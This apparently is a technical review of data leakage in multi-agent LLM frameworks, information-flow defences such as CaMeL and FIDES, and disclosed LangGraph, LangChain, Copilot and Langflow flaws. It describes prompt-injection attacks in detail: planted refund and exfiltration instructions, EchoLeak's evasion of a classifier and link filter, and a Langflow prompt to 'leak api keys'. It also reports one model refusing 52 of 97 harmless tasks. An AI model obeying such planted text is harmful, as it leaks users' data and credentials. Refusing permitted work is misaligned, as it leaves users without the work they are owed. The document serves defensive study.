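When the retriever returned four documents instead of two, the share of attempts in which MiniMax-M2.5 revealed something rose from 95 to 100 per cent, but the share in which it revealed everything fell from 21 to 6 per cent. By contrast, *ALDEN* (Lyu, He and colleagues, 2026) obtained more private data from the older Llama 2 7B as the number of retrieved passages rose. The results are compatible, because retrieving more passages gives an attacker more to take but makes it harder for the model to repeat them all in full.

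Exact matching also understates what an attacker learns. Huang and colleagues read 200 outputs by hand and found useful private information in 100, including 12 that exact matching had missed. Their systems were small and artificial, with only five documents in the retrieval test, and the study did not cover logs or reasoning traces.

### LangGraph, LlamaIndex and newer models

El Yagoubi and colleagues ran their tests between October 2025 and January 2026 but used models from 2024. They also used early versions of the frameworks, such as LangChain 0.1, and did not test LangGraph or LlamaIndex. Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026), in *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, reused 485 of the earlier study's scenarios on eight frameworks, including LangGraph and LlamaIndex. They followed one forbidden field per scenario through all seven channels, using Qwen3-32B.

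| Framework | Leak rate |
|---|---|
| AutoGen | 43.4% |
| LangChain | 25.5% |
| LangGraph | 23.7% |
| CrewAI | 21.0% |
| Semantic Kernel | 0.7% |
| LlamaIndex | 0.5% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | 0.5% |
| Google ADK | 0.3% |

These rates appear to count recorded events instead of runs, since the published overall rate of 21.4 per cent is well above the unweighted average of the eight, so they are not comparable with the earlier 68.8 per cent. The gap between the two groups of frameworks persisted when Ogundoyin and Ikram made the model's output more random, but each framework coordinated its agents differently, so the comparison does not show which feature contained the data. A low rate also may not mean careful handling. When LlamaIndex runs produced a checkable private value, it was the right one in only 36 per cent of cases.

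A second experiment helps explain LangGraph's rate. In a hierarchy of seven agents, Ogundoyin and Ikram compared runs in which the agent holding the private value could message a newly added agent directly with runs in which the value had to pass through an intermediary. In AutoGen, which passes messages along, requiring an intermediary reduced the share of runs with a disclosure from 34.0 to 2.8 per cent. In LangGraph, the share was 55.9 per cent with direct messaging and 60.3 per cent with an intermediary, so the intermediary gave no protection. This fits LangGraph's use of shared state, although other differences between the frameworks may contribute.

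The newer models tested in LangGraph differed widely. In layouts with at least four agents, the private value reached an added agent in 57 to 66 per cent of runs with GPT-5-mini and in 9 to 12 per cent with Gemini 3.7 Flash. Gemini rarely forwarded identifiers such as account numbers, but it passed on internal notes in 36 per cent of cases and criminal histories in 64 per cent. A check that recognises only number formats would miss these leaks. Neither audit tested the flagship models of autumn 2026.

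Most of the runs that leaked had done so by the third turn. In 970 runs of 20 turns each, the sensitive value had appeared in 2 per cent by the first turn, 24 per cent by the third and 35 per cent by the last. Among runs that had not yet leaked, the risk per turn was about 12 per cent over turns two and three and about 1 per cent over the last ten. Much of this pattern may come from the script. Turns that asked an agent to confirm a detail leaked 26 per cent of the time, against 1 to 3 per cent for other kinds of turn, so the timing of leaks depends on when those requests came.

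Ogundoyin and Ikram also tested a sanitiser that disguises or removes a private value unless the recipient has permission to receive it. Unauthorised disclosure fell from 96.7 to about 29 per cent, nearly the same as when the program removed every private value it detected. But the sanitiser preserved 94.1 per cent of authorised disclosures, compared with 20.5 per cent for blanket removal. Almost all the remaining unauthorised disclosures were values that the detector had failed to recognise, so a better rule about recipients would not have stopped them.

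### Exposure and harm

An obvious objection to these audits is that the nodes of one workflow are not separate parties. The shop's draft and review nodes may run on the same server and call the same model. If one passes a phone number to the other, no additional person learns it.

El Yagoubi and colleagues accept much of this. They distinguish a policy violation, in which an agent shares more than the task needs, from an increase in risk and from an actual breach, in which data reaches someone unauthorised. Their benchmark measures policy violations, and they do not claim that every violation is a breach. They add that data-protection laws such as the European Union's GDPR require organisations to limit even internal use of personal data, so unnecessary sharing may be unlawful by itself. They say it is still unclear how those laws apply to messages between agents.

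Ogundoyin and Ikram partly answer the objection by counting only unauthorised recipients. However, they added agents to the scenarios without extending anyone's permissions, so every added agent was unauthorised from the start. The rates they report also need caution, because they found an unauthorised disclosure in some channel in 61 to 63 per cent of runs but found that the value reached an unauthorised recipient in 84 to 86 per cent, which should be impossible under their definitions.

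The objection is strongest for a message between two nodes that the program deletes after the run. It is weaker for a log that the shop's developers can all read, and it fails for an argument passed to another company's tool. The objection also depends on the system serving one person at a time. *PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026) studies agents shared by several members of an organisation, where internal messages and memory can expose one user's data to another. In the refund workflow, a note about one customer's illness could surface in a reply to another customer if the shop kept the note in the store that its threads share.

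None of these audits measured how often an internal leak later exposes data to someone not entitled to it, so their results cannot be used to calculate a rate of harm. If 69 per cent of runs leave an unnecessary field in a saved state, and one such state in a thousand (an invented figure) later reaches an unauthorised person, 690 runs in a million lead to a real disclosure. Deleting checkpoints and logs sooner would reduce that number without changing the audited rate. An interceptor would reduce the audited rate, but in the trial it caused one task to fail for about every six internal leaks it prevented. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how often such leaks become real disclosures, though a developer who can withhold the data from the model does not have to make this choice.

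## Trials of designs that keep data out of the reasoning loop

A model cannot repeat a phone number or follow a hostile instruction that never enters its context. Several designs rely on this, from leaving out a single database field to hiding every retrieved document from the model that plans the work. Unlike a passage classifier, these designs work without recognising attacks. Most also act earlier than the interceptor that El Yagoubi and colleagues tested, which masked a field only after an agent had read it and passed it on. But someone has to decide beforehand what each model call needs, and a model that receives too little may fail at its task.

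### Fewer fields for each node

LangGraph nodes normally read and write the same state, but LangChain lets developers define narrower schemas that list the fields a node or graph uses. LangChain's *GraphNodeTypes* describes nodes that receive only some of the state's fields. The refund workflow's draft node could declare the complaint, policy passages, price and purchase date as its input, and the code that builds its prompt would never receive the customer's phone number. The graph can also have separate input and output schemas, so that it accepts an email and returns a reply but keeps the order in its internal state.

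Nodes can also exchange private state. LangChain's *How to pass private state between nodes* shows this with a sequence of three nodes, in which the first two share a private value and the last receives only the overall state. LangChain's *How to pass private state* applies the method to a retrieval pipeline that keeps only the question and the answer in the overall state.

These schemas organise data but do not act as permissions. LangGraph does not stop a developer from adding the phone number to the draft node's input. Private slots can still appear in streamed results and checkpoints. According to a guide hosted by Mintlify, a documentation service, LangGraph does not save one type of slot, the "ephemeral value", in checkpoints. Anyone relying on this to protect a card number should confirm it by searching a saved checkpoint.

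### Placeholders for personal details

The draft node has to greet the customer, but it does not need the customer's name. It can write a placeholder such as [NAME], which code replaces with the real name before the email is sent.

LlamaIndex's *PII Masking* demonstrates two postprocessors that replace personally identifiable information (PII) in retrieved passages with placeholders. One, which LlamaIndex still marks as beta, has a local model replace each personal detail with a tag and return the masked text with a mapping between the tags and the originals. The example in the prompt for that model is a bank's letter with two names and a credit card number. The other uses a model that recognises names and similar items in text.

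The mapping goes into the passage's metadata, which LlamaIndex leaves out of the text it sends to the answering model. A team that copies all the metadata into the shared state to trace bad answers to their source would also copy the real names. The masking model can also miss a detail. Because it reads the unmasked passage, an instruction planted there could affect its output.

### Identity and credentials at run time

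A tool often needs data that the model does not, such as a database password. LangGraph's runtime context keeps such data out of the shared state. The schema that LangChain's *StateGraph* provides for this context replaces an older configuration schema. In the example on Mintlify, the context holds a user's ID and a database connection, which nodes can read but not change.

The shop's login code can put customer number 212 in the context for the query tool, so a customer gains nothing by claiming to be someone else. Keeping the payment provider's key in the context too keeps it secret but does not prevent misuse, because a model that follows the leaflet's instruction can still request £120 through the payment tool without seeing the key.

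### The refund with the full record and with placeholders

Suppose the customer with the broken kettle signs her email "Mary Ellis" and the database holds the delivery note and her address, phone number and card details. The table compares two versions of the workflow. In one, each model call receives all the available data. In the other, code masks the email, supplies the customer number and keeps the database record outside the shared state.

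| Node | Full record in the prompt | Placeholders and selected fields |
|---|---|---|
| Read | The email, with her name and address | The email, with [NAME] and [ADDRESS] |
| Retrieve | The complaint | The complaint |
| Query | The table structure, then the full row with the delivery note | The table structure only; code supplies the customer number and keeps the row |
| Draft | The email, the policy passages and the full row | The complaint, the passages, £60 and the purchase date |
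| Review | The draft, the passages and the full row | The draft, the passages, £60 and the purchase date |
| Send (code) | The finished reply, the amount and the full row | The reply with placeholders; code restores the name and looks up the card |

With placeholders, the draft cannot include the phone number, and an instruction in the delivery note never reaches a model. The supplier's leaflet still reaches a model because it is one of the policy passages the draft node needs, so the shop still needs its check on the refund amount.

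The masking has to run before the graph starts, because masking inside the read node would leave the original email in the checkpoint of the user's input. The data can also come back later in the run:

- Tool results: the payment provider may return the cardholder's name with its confirmation.
- Error messages: a failed delivery may produce a message with the full email address, which a retry then puts into the prompt.
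- Message history: if the send node appends the restored reply to the message list, the read node receives the real name when Mary Ellis writes again.

Restoring the placeholders creates a further risk. If the workflow also reports faulty kettles to the supplier, an instruction in the leaflet could lead the model to include [ADDRESS] in that report. Code that fills in every placeholder would then send the supplier the real address, even though no model received it. To prevent this, the code has to check which values may go to which recipient.

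### Values by reference

The dual-LLM pattern, which the programmer Simon Willison described in 2023, applies the same principle to whole documents. One model plans the work and calls tools but never reads untrusted text. That text is read by a separate "quarantined" model, which has no tools. The planner refers to the text by a variable name, and code substitutes the contents when a tool needs them.

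Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, built a planner of this kind at Microsoft, called FIDES. One of their examples is a request to summarise the latest three emails and send the summary to a colleague:

1. The planner calls the email tool. Code stores the untrusted text in a variable and shows the planner only its name.
2. The planner asks the quarantined model for a summary of that variable. Code stores the summary in another variable.
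3. The planner calls the messaging tool, with the recipient from the user's request and the summary's variable as the message. Code fills in the text.

The planner never receives the email's text, so a hostile email cannot make it forward the whole mailbox. The email can still spoil the summary, for example if it contains an instruction that makes the quarantined model leave the summary empty.

Sometimes the planner needs information from a text to choose the next step. FIDES can then limit the quarantined model's answer to yes or no, or to a fixed list of options, and pass only that answer to the planner. In the refund workflow, the question might be whether the customer reports a fault. A yes or no can't contain an instruction, though hostile text can still cause the wrong answer.

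CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, has the planner write its whole plan as a restricted Python program before any tool runs. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends the design, an interpreter then runs the program and records where each value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter passes the call, its arguments and these records to a policy, a Python function that allows or denies the call.

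A graph workflow already has some of this protection, because its developer defines the edges before any data arrives. If the leaflet contains an instruction to delete the customer table, the instruction has no effect unless some node can delete tables. But CaMeL and FIDES treat the user's request as trusted, and the shop's requests come from customers, who may be attackers. The shop would have to treat its own graph as the trusted plan and the customer's email as untrusted data.

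### Labels that follow the data

*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that limiting what data a component can see does not control what happens to the data afterwards. Labels control this later use because code attaches them to each value and carries them over to everything computed from it.

FIDES uses one label for confidentiality and one for integrity. The confidentiality label can list the people who may read a value. When two values are combined, only people on both lists may read the result:

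readers of the result = readers of x ∩ readers of y

Suppose order 4471 is open to customer 212 and the refund staff, and another buyer's complaint is open to customer 305 and the refund staff. A draft based on both is open only to the refund staff, so the code blocks it from being emailed to customer 212. This works even if the draft paraphrases the complaint, because the draft's label depends on its sources, not its wording.

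The integrity label is either trusted or untrusted, and any untrusted input makes the result untrusted. Costa and colleagues use two basic policies. A consequential tool call may run only if the call and its arguments depend only on trusted data, and a message may be sent only if every recipient is allowed to read everything in it. Developers can relax the first policy for particular arguments, for instance by allowing untrusted text in the body of a message but not in the choice of recipient.

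The labels can be stricter than necessary. If the draft node reads a complaint but doesn't use it, its output still gets the stricter label, because code cannot reliably determine which parts of the context influenced a model. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) lists this as an open problem. FIDES reduces it by keeping restricted text in variables, so the planner's context stays trusted.

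### FIDES on simulated tasks

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in four simulated settings: an office workspace, travel booking, banking and the chat program Slack. Attackers plant instructions in the data that tools return. The table shows results with GPT-4o, averaged over five runs. The first four columns show tasks completed without an attack, and the last shows the number of injections that succeeded in a separate test.

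| Planner | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | Injections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no policies | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 152 |
| Basic, with policies | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 0 |
| FIDES, no policies | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% | 21 |
| FIDES, with policies | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 0 |

FIDES's reported gain of 8 per cent in completed tasks is over a basic planner under the same policies, which had cut that planner's average from 84 to 42 per cent. FIDES with policies averaged 50 per cent, 34 percentage points below the basic planner without policies.

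About 24 of those points were lost even with the policies switched off, so that part of the loss comes from handling text by reference. GPT-4o confused variable names and did not use the quarantined model consistently. The reasoning model o1 completed only 6.3 per cent fewer tasks with FIDES than with the basic planner, again with policies off. Newer models may therefore avoid most of this loss.

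Better models cannot complete tasks that the policies forbid. Many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, and Costa and colleagues regard the resulting failures as intended. They found that the sequence of tool calls depends on what the tools return in about 43 per cent of the banking and Slack tasks, but in no more than 10 per cent of tasks in the other two settings. The gap between FIDES with policies and the unprotected planner was also largest in banking and Slack.

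The zero in the last column excludes three attacks that AgentDojo recorded as successes against FIDES with policies. Costa and colleagues discounted them after inspection because the policy allowed the action or the planted text changed only the wording of an output. The result shows that no attack in the benchmark broke the policies, but a false refund rule could still end up in a reply. Costa and colleagues also labelled as untrusted every field that at least one of the benchmark's attacks targets, a list that a real shop would not have.

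The other defence in this trial, Tool Filter, has the model discard unneeded tools before it starts. It let 20 injections through, about as many as FIDES without policies. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) report in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that CaMeL was much more secure than two prompt-only defences in its original evaluation, also on AgentDojo, with a modest drop in completed tasks. One of those defences marks off the retrieved text, and the other repeats the task after it.

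### CaMeL with its policies switched on

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) similarly describes CaMeL as stopping nearly all of AgentDojo's attacks while completing a comparable number of tasks. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) report less favourable results from an independent test in *The LLMbda Calculus*. They reran CaMeL three times on each of the 16 banking tasks and compared it with their own agent, RANDORI. The injection counts cover only runs that finished.

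| System and model | Tasks completed, no attack | Successful injections |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL without policies, GPT-5.2 | 66.7% | 1 of 240 |
| CaMeL without policies, MiMo-v2.5 | 70.8% | 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL with policies, GPT-5.2 | 37.5% | 0 of 231 |
| CaMeL with policies, MiMo-v2.5 | 37.5% | 0 of 357 |
| RANDORI with policies, GPT-5.2 | 75.0% | 2 of 432 |
| RANDORI with policies, MiMo-v2.5 | 64.6% | 0 of 432 |

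CaMeL's task completion rate fell by about 30 percentage points when its policies were switched on. The policies stopped injections that had succeeded in under 1 per cent of runs without them. The margins of error are wide because there are so few tasks, and CaMeL's is more than 20 points either way. Banking is also the setting where tasks most often depend on the content of a file.

The design stopped most attacks even without policies. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attacker needed a tool that the plan for the user's task would never call. The other 47 are a better test of the policies, because the plan already included the action the attacker wanted. The leaflet's request for a double refund is the same kind of attack, since the refund workflow makes payments anyway.

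RANDORI keeps its task success by letting the planning model endorse particular untrusted values before it receives any outside data. Without endorsement, its success with MiMo-v2.5 fell to 54.2 per cent. Both successful injections were on one task, in which the agent has to read a text file and make the payment it describes. The attacker had replaced the contents of the file. Blocking endorsement stops that attack but also makes the task impossible. A doctored refund policy would raise the same problem, because the shop wants the workflow to follow its refund policy.

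Other 2026 designs also complete fewer tasks when they enforce policies. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) reports that its system completed roughly twice as many Slack tasks as CaMeL when both enforced policies. Garby and colleagues cite a result from the same project that shows a smaller advantage. In that result, enforcing policies reduced the system's score from 15 to 8 of 21 tasks, while CaMeL completed 7. The size of the advantage may depend on the model or the system version.

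### Leaks around the labels

Labels protect only the flows that the code tracks, and Garby and colleagues found gaps in CaMeL's tracking. Suppose a variable called "rich" starts as true, and the program sets it to false only if the account balance is low. When the balance is high, the program skips that line, so the variable keeps its public label. Its value still reveals that the balance is high, and an email that depends on it can be sent.

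Another gap in CaMeL is that its labels do not cover the loop that retries its program after a failure. Whether a policy blocked an attempt can reveal one yes-or-no fact about secret data, so an attacker who can cause many attempts could recover the whole secret. RANDORI avoids the problem by correcting its program on artificial data before the program accesses the real account.

They also found that inserting an untrusted value into a text template could make the value count as trusted. LangGraph developers who add labels should especially look for this error, since nodes often build prompts by inserting text from the shared state into a template.

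FIDES has a similar, deliberate limit. It restricts direct flows of data, but someone who can see which tools the agent calls may still infer something about the private data that influenced those calls. Costa and colleagues argue that blocking these indirect flows too would stop the agent from taking almost any outside action after it reads confidential data.

### Data that becomes an instruction at the next agent

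Protecting each agent separately does not protect a whole workflow. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed this with three CaMeL agents, all using GPT-5.2. A coordinator could call one agent that reads a database and another that sends messages. The user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack, but the database contained an instruction to email the applicants' data to an outside address.

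The coordinator and the database agent followed the same programs as they did without the attack. But the coordinator then wrote the summary into its request to the messaging agent. That agent treated the whole request as a trusted instruction, and its planner added the outside email.

The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each request from one agent to another into a message that the next planner reads and a set of variables whose contents it cannot see. The interpreter is meant to reject any message that depends on a tool's output. The test used a version of AgentDojo that divides the tools among several agents, with 949 combinations of task and attack per model.

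| Model | Tasks, no CaMeL | Tasks, separate CaMeL agents | Tasks, multi-CaMeL | Attacks, no CaMeL | Attacks, separate CaMeL agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% | 53.6% | 52.6% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% | 2.1% | 0.0% |

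No attack succeeded against multi-CaMeL with any model. Every attack that succeeded against the separate CaMeL agents had crossed from one agent to another as part of a request.

GPT-5.5 lost 20.6 percentage points in this test, although Peters-Gill and colleagues call the loss modest for the strongest models. On AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, GPT-5.5 lost 8 points and Fable 5 lost 20.5. Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 harmless AgentDojo tasks, perhaps because it associated them with attacks. On the remaining tasks, multi-CaMeL reduced its success rate from 91.1 to 84.4 per cent. These tests ran with policies switched off, so a full CaMeL configuration might complete fewer tasks.

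The benchmark cannot show a security benefit from CaMeL for GPT-5.5, because none of its attacks worked on that model even without CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that the model is immune, because attackers who adapted to their targets in a large public competition succeeded against every frontier model tested. An organization deciding whether to use CaMeL with a strong model therefore has to weigh a measured loss of completed tasks against a risk that the benchmark's fixed attacks do not measure.

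The failures also show how hiding data can cause accidental errors. In several AssetOpsBench runs, an agent could not find data for the machine or dates in the request and returned data for similar ones. The coordinator had written its program in advance, so it continued without detecting the substitution. In the shop, a planner that never sees the order could similarly fail to detect that a query had fetched the wrong one.

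Multi-CaMeL covers agents arranged in a tree, where each agent takes requests from a single parent. Peters-Gill and colleagues leave cycles and shared state to future work, and the refund workflow has both. A LangGraph developer can still apply the principle by writing each node's instructions as fixed text and giving models with tools only references to untrusted text.

### Recovery after a blocked call

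Under FIDES's rules, the label on a planner's context can only become stricter, so a planner that reads one untrusted page directly may be unable to send a message for the rest of the run. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that looks for a permitted alternative instead of just refusing the call. It can ask a person or a program to approve that one call, apply a registered tool that removes the secrets, or send a temporary copy of the agent to read the page. The original agent's label then stays the same, and the copy can return only an answer from a fixed list, though a hostile page can still make it choose the wrong one.

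APPA also calculates the label a call would produce before running it. If it checked only the agent's current label, a tool that reads a confidential ledger and emails it in one step would pass, and the email would go out before the label changed.

Kravchenko and colleagues report that between 64.2 and 91 per cent of tasks succeeded and that no attack succeeded in 1,320 protected runs. If the runs were independent, the true success rate of these attacks could still be as high as about 0.2 per cent. They also describe Prudentia, an earlier successor to FIDES, which shows the model the labels and policies so that it can plan around them, and lets it either endorse untrusted data or ask the user for approval.

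### Upkeep, lost content and indirect identifiers

Someone has to write the labels and policies and keep them up to date. *SPA* (2026) points out that CaMeL's guarantees depend on a correct and complete policy for each tool, whereas FIDES can apply one general rule about where data may flow. But that rule needs accurate labels. If the shop marks its whole policy collection as trusted, the supplier's leaflet becomes trusted too. APPA can be adopted gradually because it treats data from unlabelled tools as unknown and requires a decision only when a later call depends on that data. A fixed graph also takes less of this work than a general assistant. In the refund workflow, for example, only payment and email need strict rules.

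Some tasks, such as following a repair manual that the agent has just downloaded, cannot succeed without the content itself. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests human approval for such cases. Approval keeps these tasks possible, but frequent requests may lead people to approve them without reading.

Placeholders can also make answers worse, as Green and colleagues found with reasoning traces. Costa and colleagues describe a banking task in which the agent should change a password if it finds a suspicious transaction. FIDES had hidden the transactions' descriptions, so the planner changed the password based on the amount alone. AgentDojo counted this as a success, although the planner had effectively guessed. None of the trials described here measured how LlamaIndex's masking of passages affects answers.

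None of these trials measured how often a person remains identifiable after masking. A customer who writes that she needs the kettle for the only bakery on a small island has identified herself, even if code replaces her name and address. The shop could give the draft node only a short record of the email, such as "kettle, no longer heats, wants refund". That removes the mention of the bakery, but also anything else in the email that should affect the reply, such as a question about a second order.

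## Faults found in deployed frameworks and applications

All the designs above depend on the framework underneath them working as intended. In 2025 and 2026, security researchers found faults in that software, including in the code that saves and reloads a LangGraph workflow's state. A disclosed fault shows that someone could have reached the data in particular versions, but not how often anyone did. Researchers also choose what to examine, so a framework with many published faults may just have been examined more than one with none. Many of them work for companies that sell protection against such faults.

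The faults below have CVE numbers, which identify them in a public catalogue, and most have a severity score from 0 to 10.

### A search through saved checkpoints

*From SQLi to RCE* (Porat, 2026), a report from the security company Check Point, describes three flaws in LangGraph's checkpointers, the components that write checkpoints to a database and read them back. The SQLite checkpointer stores each checkpoint as one row. The row holds identifiers for the thread, the checkpoint and its parent, the saved state as a block of bytes, and metadata such as the user's name and the step number. In the refund workflow, the saved state could include Mary Ellis's email, her order and every draft.

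An application can search checkpoints by their metadata, for example to show a customer her past claims. Each search condition has a field name, such as "user_id", and a value. The SQLite checkpointer passed the value to the database separately, as data, but pasted the field name directly into the SQL. A user who could choose that name could rewrite the query. This flaw, CVE-2025-67644, is SQL injection like the LlamaIndex faults described earlier, except that no model wrote the query. The LangGraph maintainers' advisory, *LangGraph's SQLite is vulnerable to SQL injection via metadata filter key* (GitHub, 2025), includes an example in which the altered search returns every checkpoint in the database.

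The second flaw, CVE-2026-28277, was in the code that turns saved bytes back into Python objects. The saved data could specify a Python function for rebuilding an object, and LangGraph called whatever function was specified. Anyone who controlled the bytes could therefore run commands on the server. An attacker would normally need write access to the checkpoint database to do this, so the maintainers call the flaw a "post-exploitation" issue, meaning it matters only after another breach (GitHub, *LangGraph checkpoint loading has unsafe msgpack deserialization*, 2026).

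Porat showed that an attacker could use the first flaw to exploit the second. By rewriting a query, the attacker could make the database return a row that nobody had stored, which LangGraph then loaded as a genuine checkpoint. This attack required access only to the search. The Hacker News, a security news site, lists severity scores of 7.3 and 6.8 for the two flaws, but each score covers only one flaw and understates the danger of combining them.

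The third flaw, CVE-2026-27022, let users alter searches in the Redis checkpointer. Check Point's summary for customers describes the combined attack as possible with either SQLite or Redis, but Porat demonstrates it only with SQLite. GitLab's *CVE-2026-27022* (2026) places the Redis flaw in a JavaScript package, while the loading flaw is in a Python one. The only effect it mentions is that altered searches could bypass access controls. The documented risk for Redis users is therefore that someone reads another person's saved state.

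### Exposed configurations and fixed versions

An application was exposed to these search flaws if its developers ran LangGraph on their own server, used the SQLite or Redis checkpointer, and let users control the filter in `get_state_history()`. LangChain's managed service, LangSmith Deployment, was not exposed, because it uses PostgreSQL and does not let customers install their own checkpointers. Check Point cites LangGraph's roughly 46.5 million monthly downloads, but that figure does not show how many applications met all three conditions.

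The maintainers doubt that the SQLite flaw always gives an attacker new access, since users who are allowed to choose any field name probably have access to the database already. They accept that it could still bypass an application's own rules for keeping users' data separate. The shop's page of past claims would depend on such a rule.

The search failed first. The loader then accepted the returned row without checking it, and later nodes would have accepted the rebuilt state in the same way. A check on user input could have stopped the attack if it covered requests for past claims as well as new emails, accepted only a fixed list of field names, and took the customer number from the login. Check Point also warns that self-hosted LangGraph has no built-in authentication, so developers have to put their own in front of it.

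LangChain has fixed all three flaws, along with two similar ones that followed in the summer.

| Flaw | Affected part | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-67644 | Search in the SQLite checkpointer | langgraph-checkpoint-sqlite 3.0.1 |
| CVE-2026-28277 | Loading of checkpoints in msgpack, a binary format | langgraph 1.0.10, with strict mode on |
| CVE-2026-27022 | Search in the Redis checkpointer (JavaScript) | langgraph-checkpoint-redis 1.0.2 |
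| Unsafe JSON loading (July 2026) | Loading of checkpoints in JSON, a text format | langgraph-checkpoint 4.1.1 |
| CVE-2026-48121 | Lookup in the MongoDB checkpointer (JavaScript) | langgraph-checkpoint-mongodb 1.3.1 |

Porat reported the first three in November 2025. LangChain fixed the SQLite search three weeks later, which blocked the combined attack, and released the loading fix in March 2026. By default, langgraph 1.0.10 still rebuilds unfamiliar object types and only logs a warning. Developers have to turn on strict mode to block them. LangGraph then derives the permitted types from the graph's own schemas, although some checkpointers do not support this list and may skip the check.

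The two summer flaws resemble the earlier ones. PyPA's *LangGraph Checkpoint* (2026), an advisory from Python's packaging project, covers unsafe loading of saved data in the default settings of the PostgreSQL and SQLite checkpointers. An attacker would again need write access to that data, and the maintainers know of no attack. GCVE's *Langgraphjs* describes the MongoDB flaw, in which an application could receive another tenant's checkpoints if it passed on a thread identifier without checking that the identifier was plain text.

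### Model output mistaken for a saved object

*LangDrained* (Tokarev, 2026), a March report from the data-security company Cyera, had already described three flaws in LangChain and LangGraph. One was the SQLite search flaw, which several researchers found independently. The June report also covers that flaw, so the two reports describe five different flaws in total.

The most severe of Tokarev's three vulnerabilities, CVE-2025-68664, scored 9.3. LangChain marks its own objects with a special key when it saves them, so that it can identify them on reloading. It did not check whether ordinary data already contained that key, so it could load ordinary data as one of its own objects. One type of object represented a secret, and by default the loader replaced it with the value of an environment variable, where many servers store their API keys.

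The ordinary data could come from a model. A planted passage might lead the model to put such an object in the metadata of its reply, and LangChain's streaming or logging code might then save and reload that reply. The reloaded result would contain the real key, even though no model had received it. Keeping credentials out of the prompt therefore does not protect them if later code treats the model's output as its own saved data. An attacker would still need some way to read the result.

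In this case the saving step failed, and the loading step accepted its output without checking it. A check on messages between nodes could have stopped the attack by accepting only the expected fields from each model reply, as plain text. LangChain repaired the saving code in versions 0.3.81 and 1.2.5 of langchain-core and stopped filling in secrets by default. The problem then returned in a milder form as CVE-2026-44843. According to *LangChain Sicherheitslücke*, an article in the German web magazine DrWeb, older parts of LangChain again rebuilt too many types of object. The flaw affected only applications that passed on structured input without validating it, and versions 0.3.85 and 1.3.3 fix it.

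The remaining flaw Tokarev found, CVE-2026-34070, concerned prompt templates. A template can name a file of worked examples, and LangChain opened that file without checking where it was. On a platform where users share templates, a malicious template could load a credentials file from the server into a prompt. This happens before any model call, so the check belongs in the code that accepts the template. Version 1.2.22 of langchain-core fixes the flaw. Tokarev demonstrated how these flaws work, but neither he nor The Hacker News (2026), in its account of his findings, reports any attacks that used them.

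### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows how retrieved text can expose data in a finished product. Copilot is an assistant that answers questions using a user's emails and files. The security company Aim Security disclosed the flaw in June 2025, after reporting it to Microsoft. An attacker only had to send the user an email, and the user did not have to open it or click on anything. If the user later asked Copilot a related question, the retriever could fetch that email along with private documents. Instructions in the email then led the model to put private data into the web address of an image, and the user's browser sent the data out when it automatically requested the image.

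Several protections failed in turn. Microsoft's injection classifier missed the email because it was worded as advice to its human recipient and never mentioned an AI. The model-written attacks that Prompt Guard missed in Yin and colleagues' experiment similarly succeeded because they didn't look like commands. A filter on the final output removed outside links but missed one way of writing them. The browser's list of permitted sites included Microsoft services that could forward a request.

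The browser loaded an image from an address that the model had written, so the most direct remedy is a stricter output check that displays only images whose addresses come from the program itself. FIDES-style labels would also have applied if the developers had counted loading an image as sending a message. A prompt-only defence would have left the decision to the model that read the email.

Microsoft fixed the EchoLeak flaw on its own servers and said it had affected no customers, so this too is a demonstration by researchers. Customers cannot easily check such a claim about a hosted service. Some fixes may get little public explanation. DrWeb mentions three Copilot flaws that Microsoft patched quietly.

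### Attacks on Langflow

Langflow is an open-source tool in which developers build workflows by connecting components on a screen. In March 2026, attackers began exploiting a flaw in it, CVE-2026-33017, within 20 hours of the flaw's publication, according to The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaw CVE-2026-33017 Triggers Attacks within 20 Hours of Disclosure* (2026). Langflow lets developers publish workflows that anyone can run without logging in. The server also let visitors replace the workflow's definition with their own, and it ran any Python code in the replacement's nodes without restrictions. The security company Sysdig observed attackers taking keys and credentials, some of which gave access to connected databases. Aviral Srivastava, who found the flaw, said the proper remedy was to run only the definition stored on the server.

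Help Net Security's *Attackers using Langflow flaw for credential harvesting (CVE-2026-55255)* (2026) reports that, in Langflow versions before 1.9.2, a logged-in user could run someone else's workflow by supplying its identifier. Sysdig saw an attacker do this from 25 June and send the hijacked workflows a prompt to "leak api keys". The aim was the same as in the EchoLeak demonstration, but this was a real attack, and the hostile text arrived as user input instead of in a retrieved passage.

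The server never checked who owned the workflow, and every node then ran with the owner's credentials. Checking that the logged-in user was the owner would have prevented this. Sysdig considers the flaw redundant on a server with a single customer, because the same attacker could already run code there through CVE-2026-33017. The flaw is more serious on a shared service, where separate sandboxes for each customer do not contain it because the service itself runs the victim's workflow inside the victim's sandbox.

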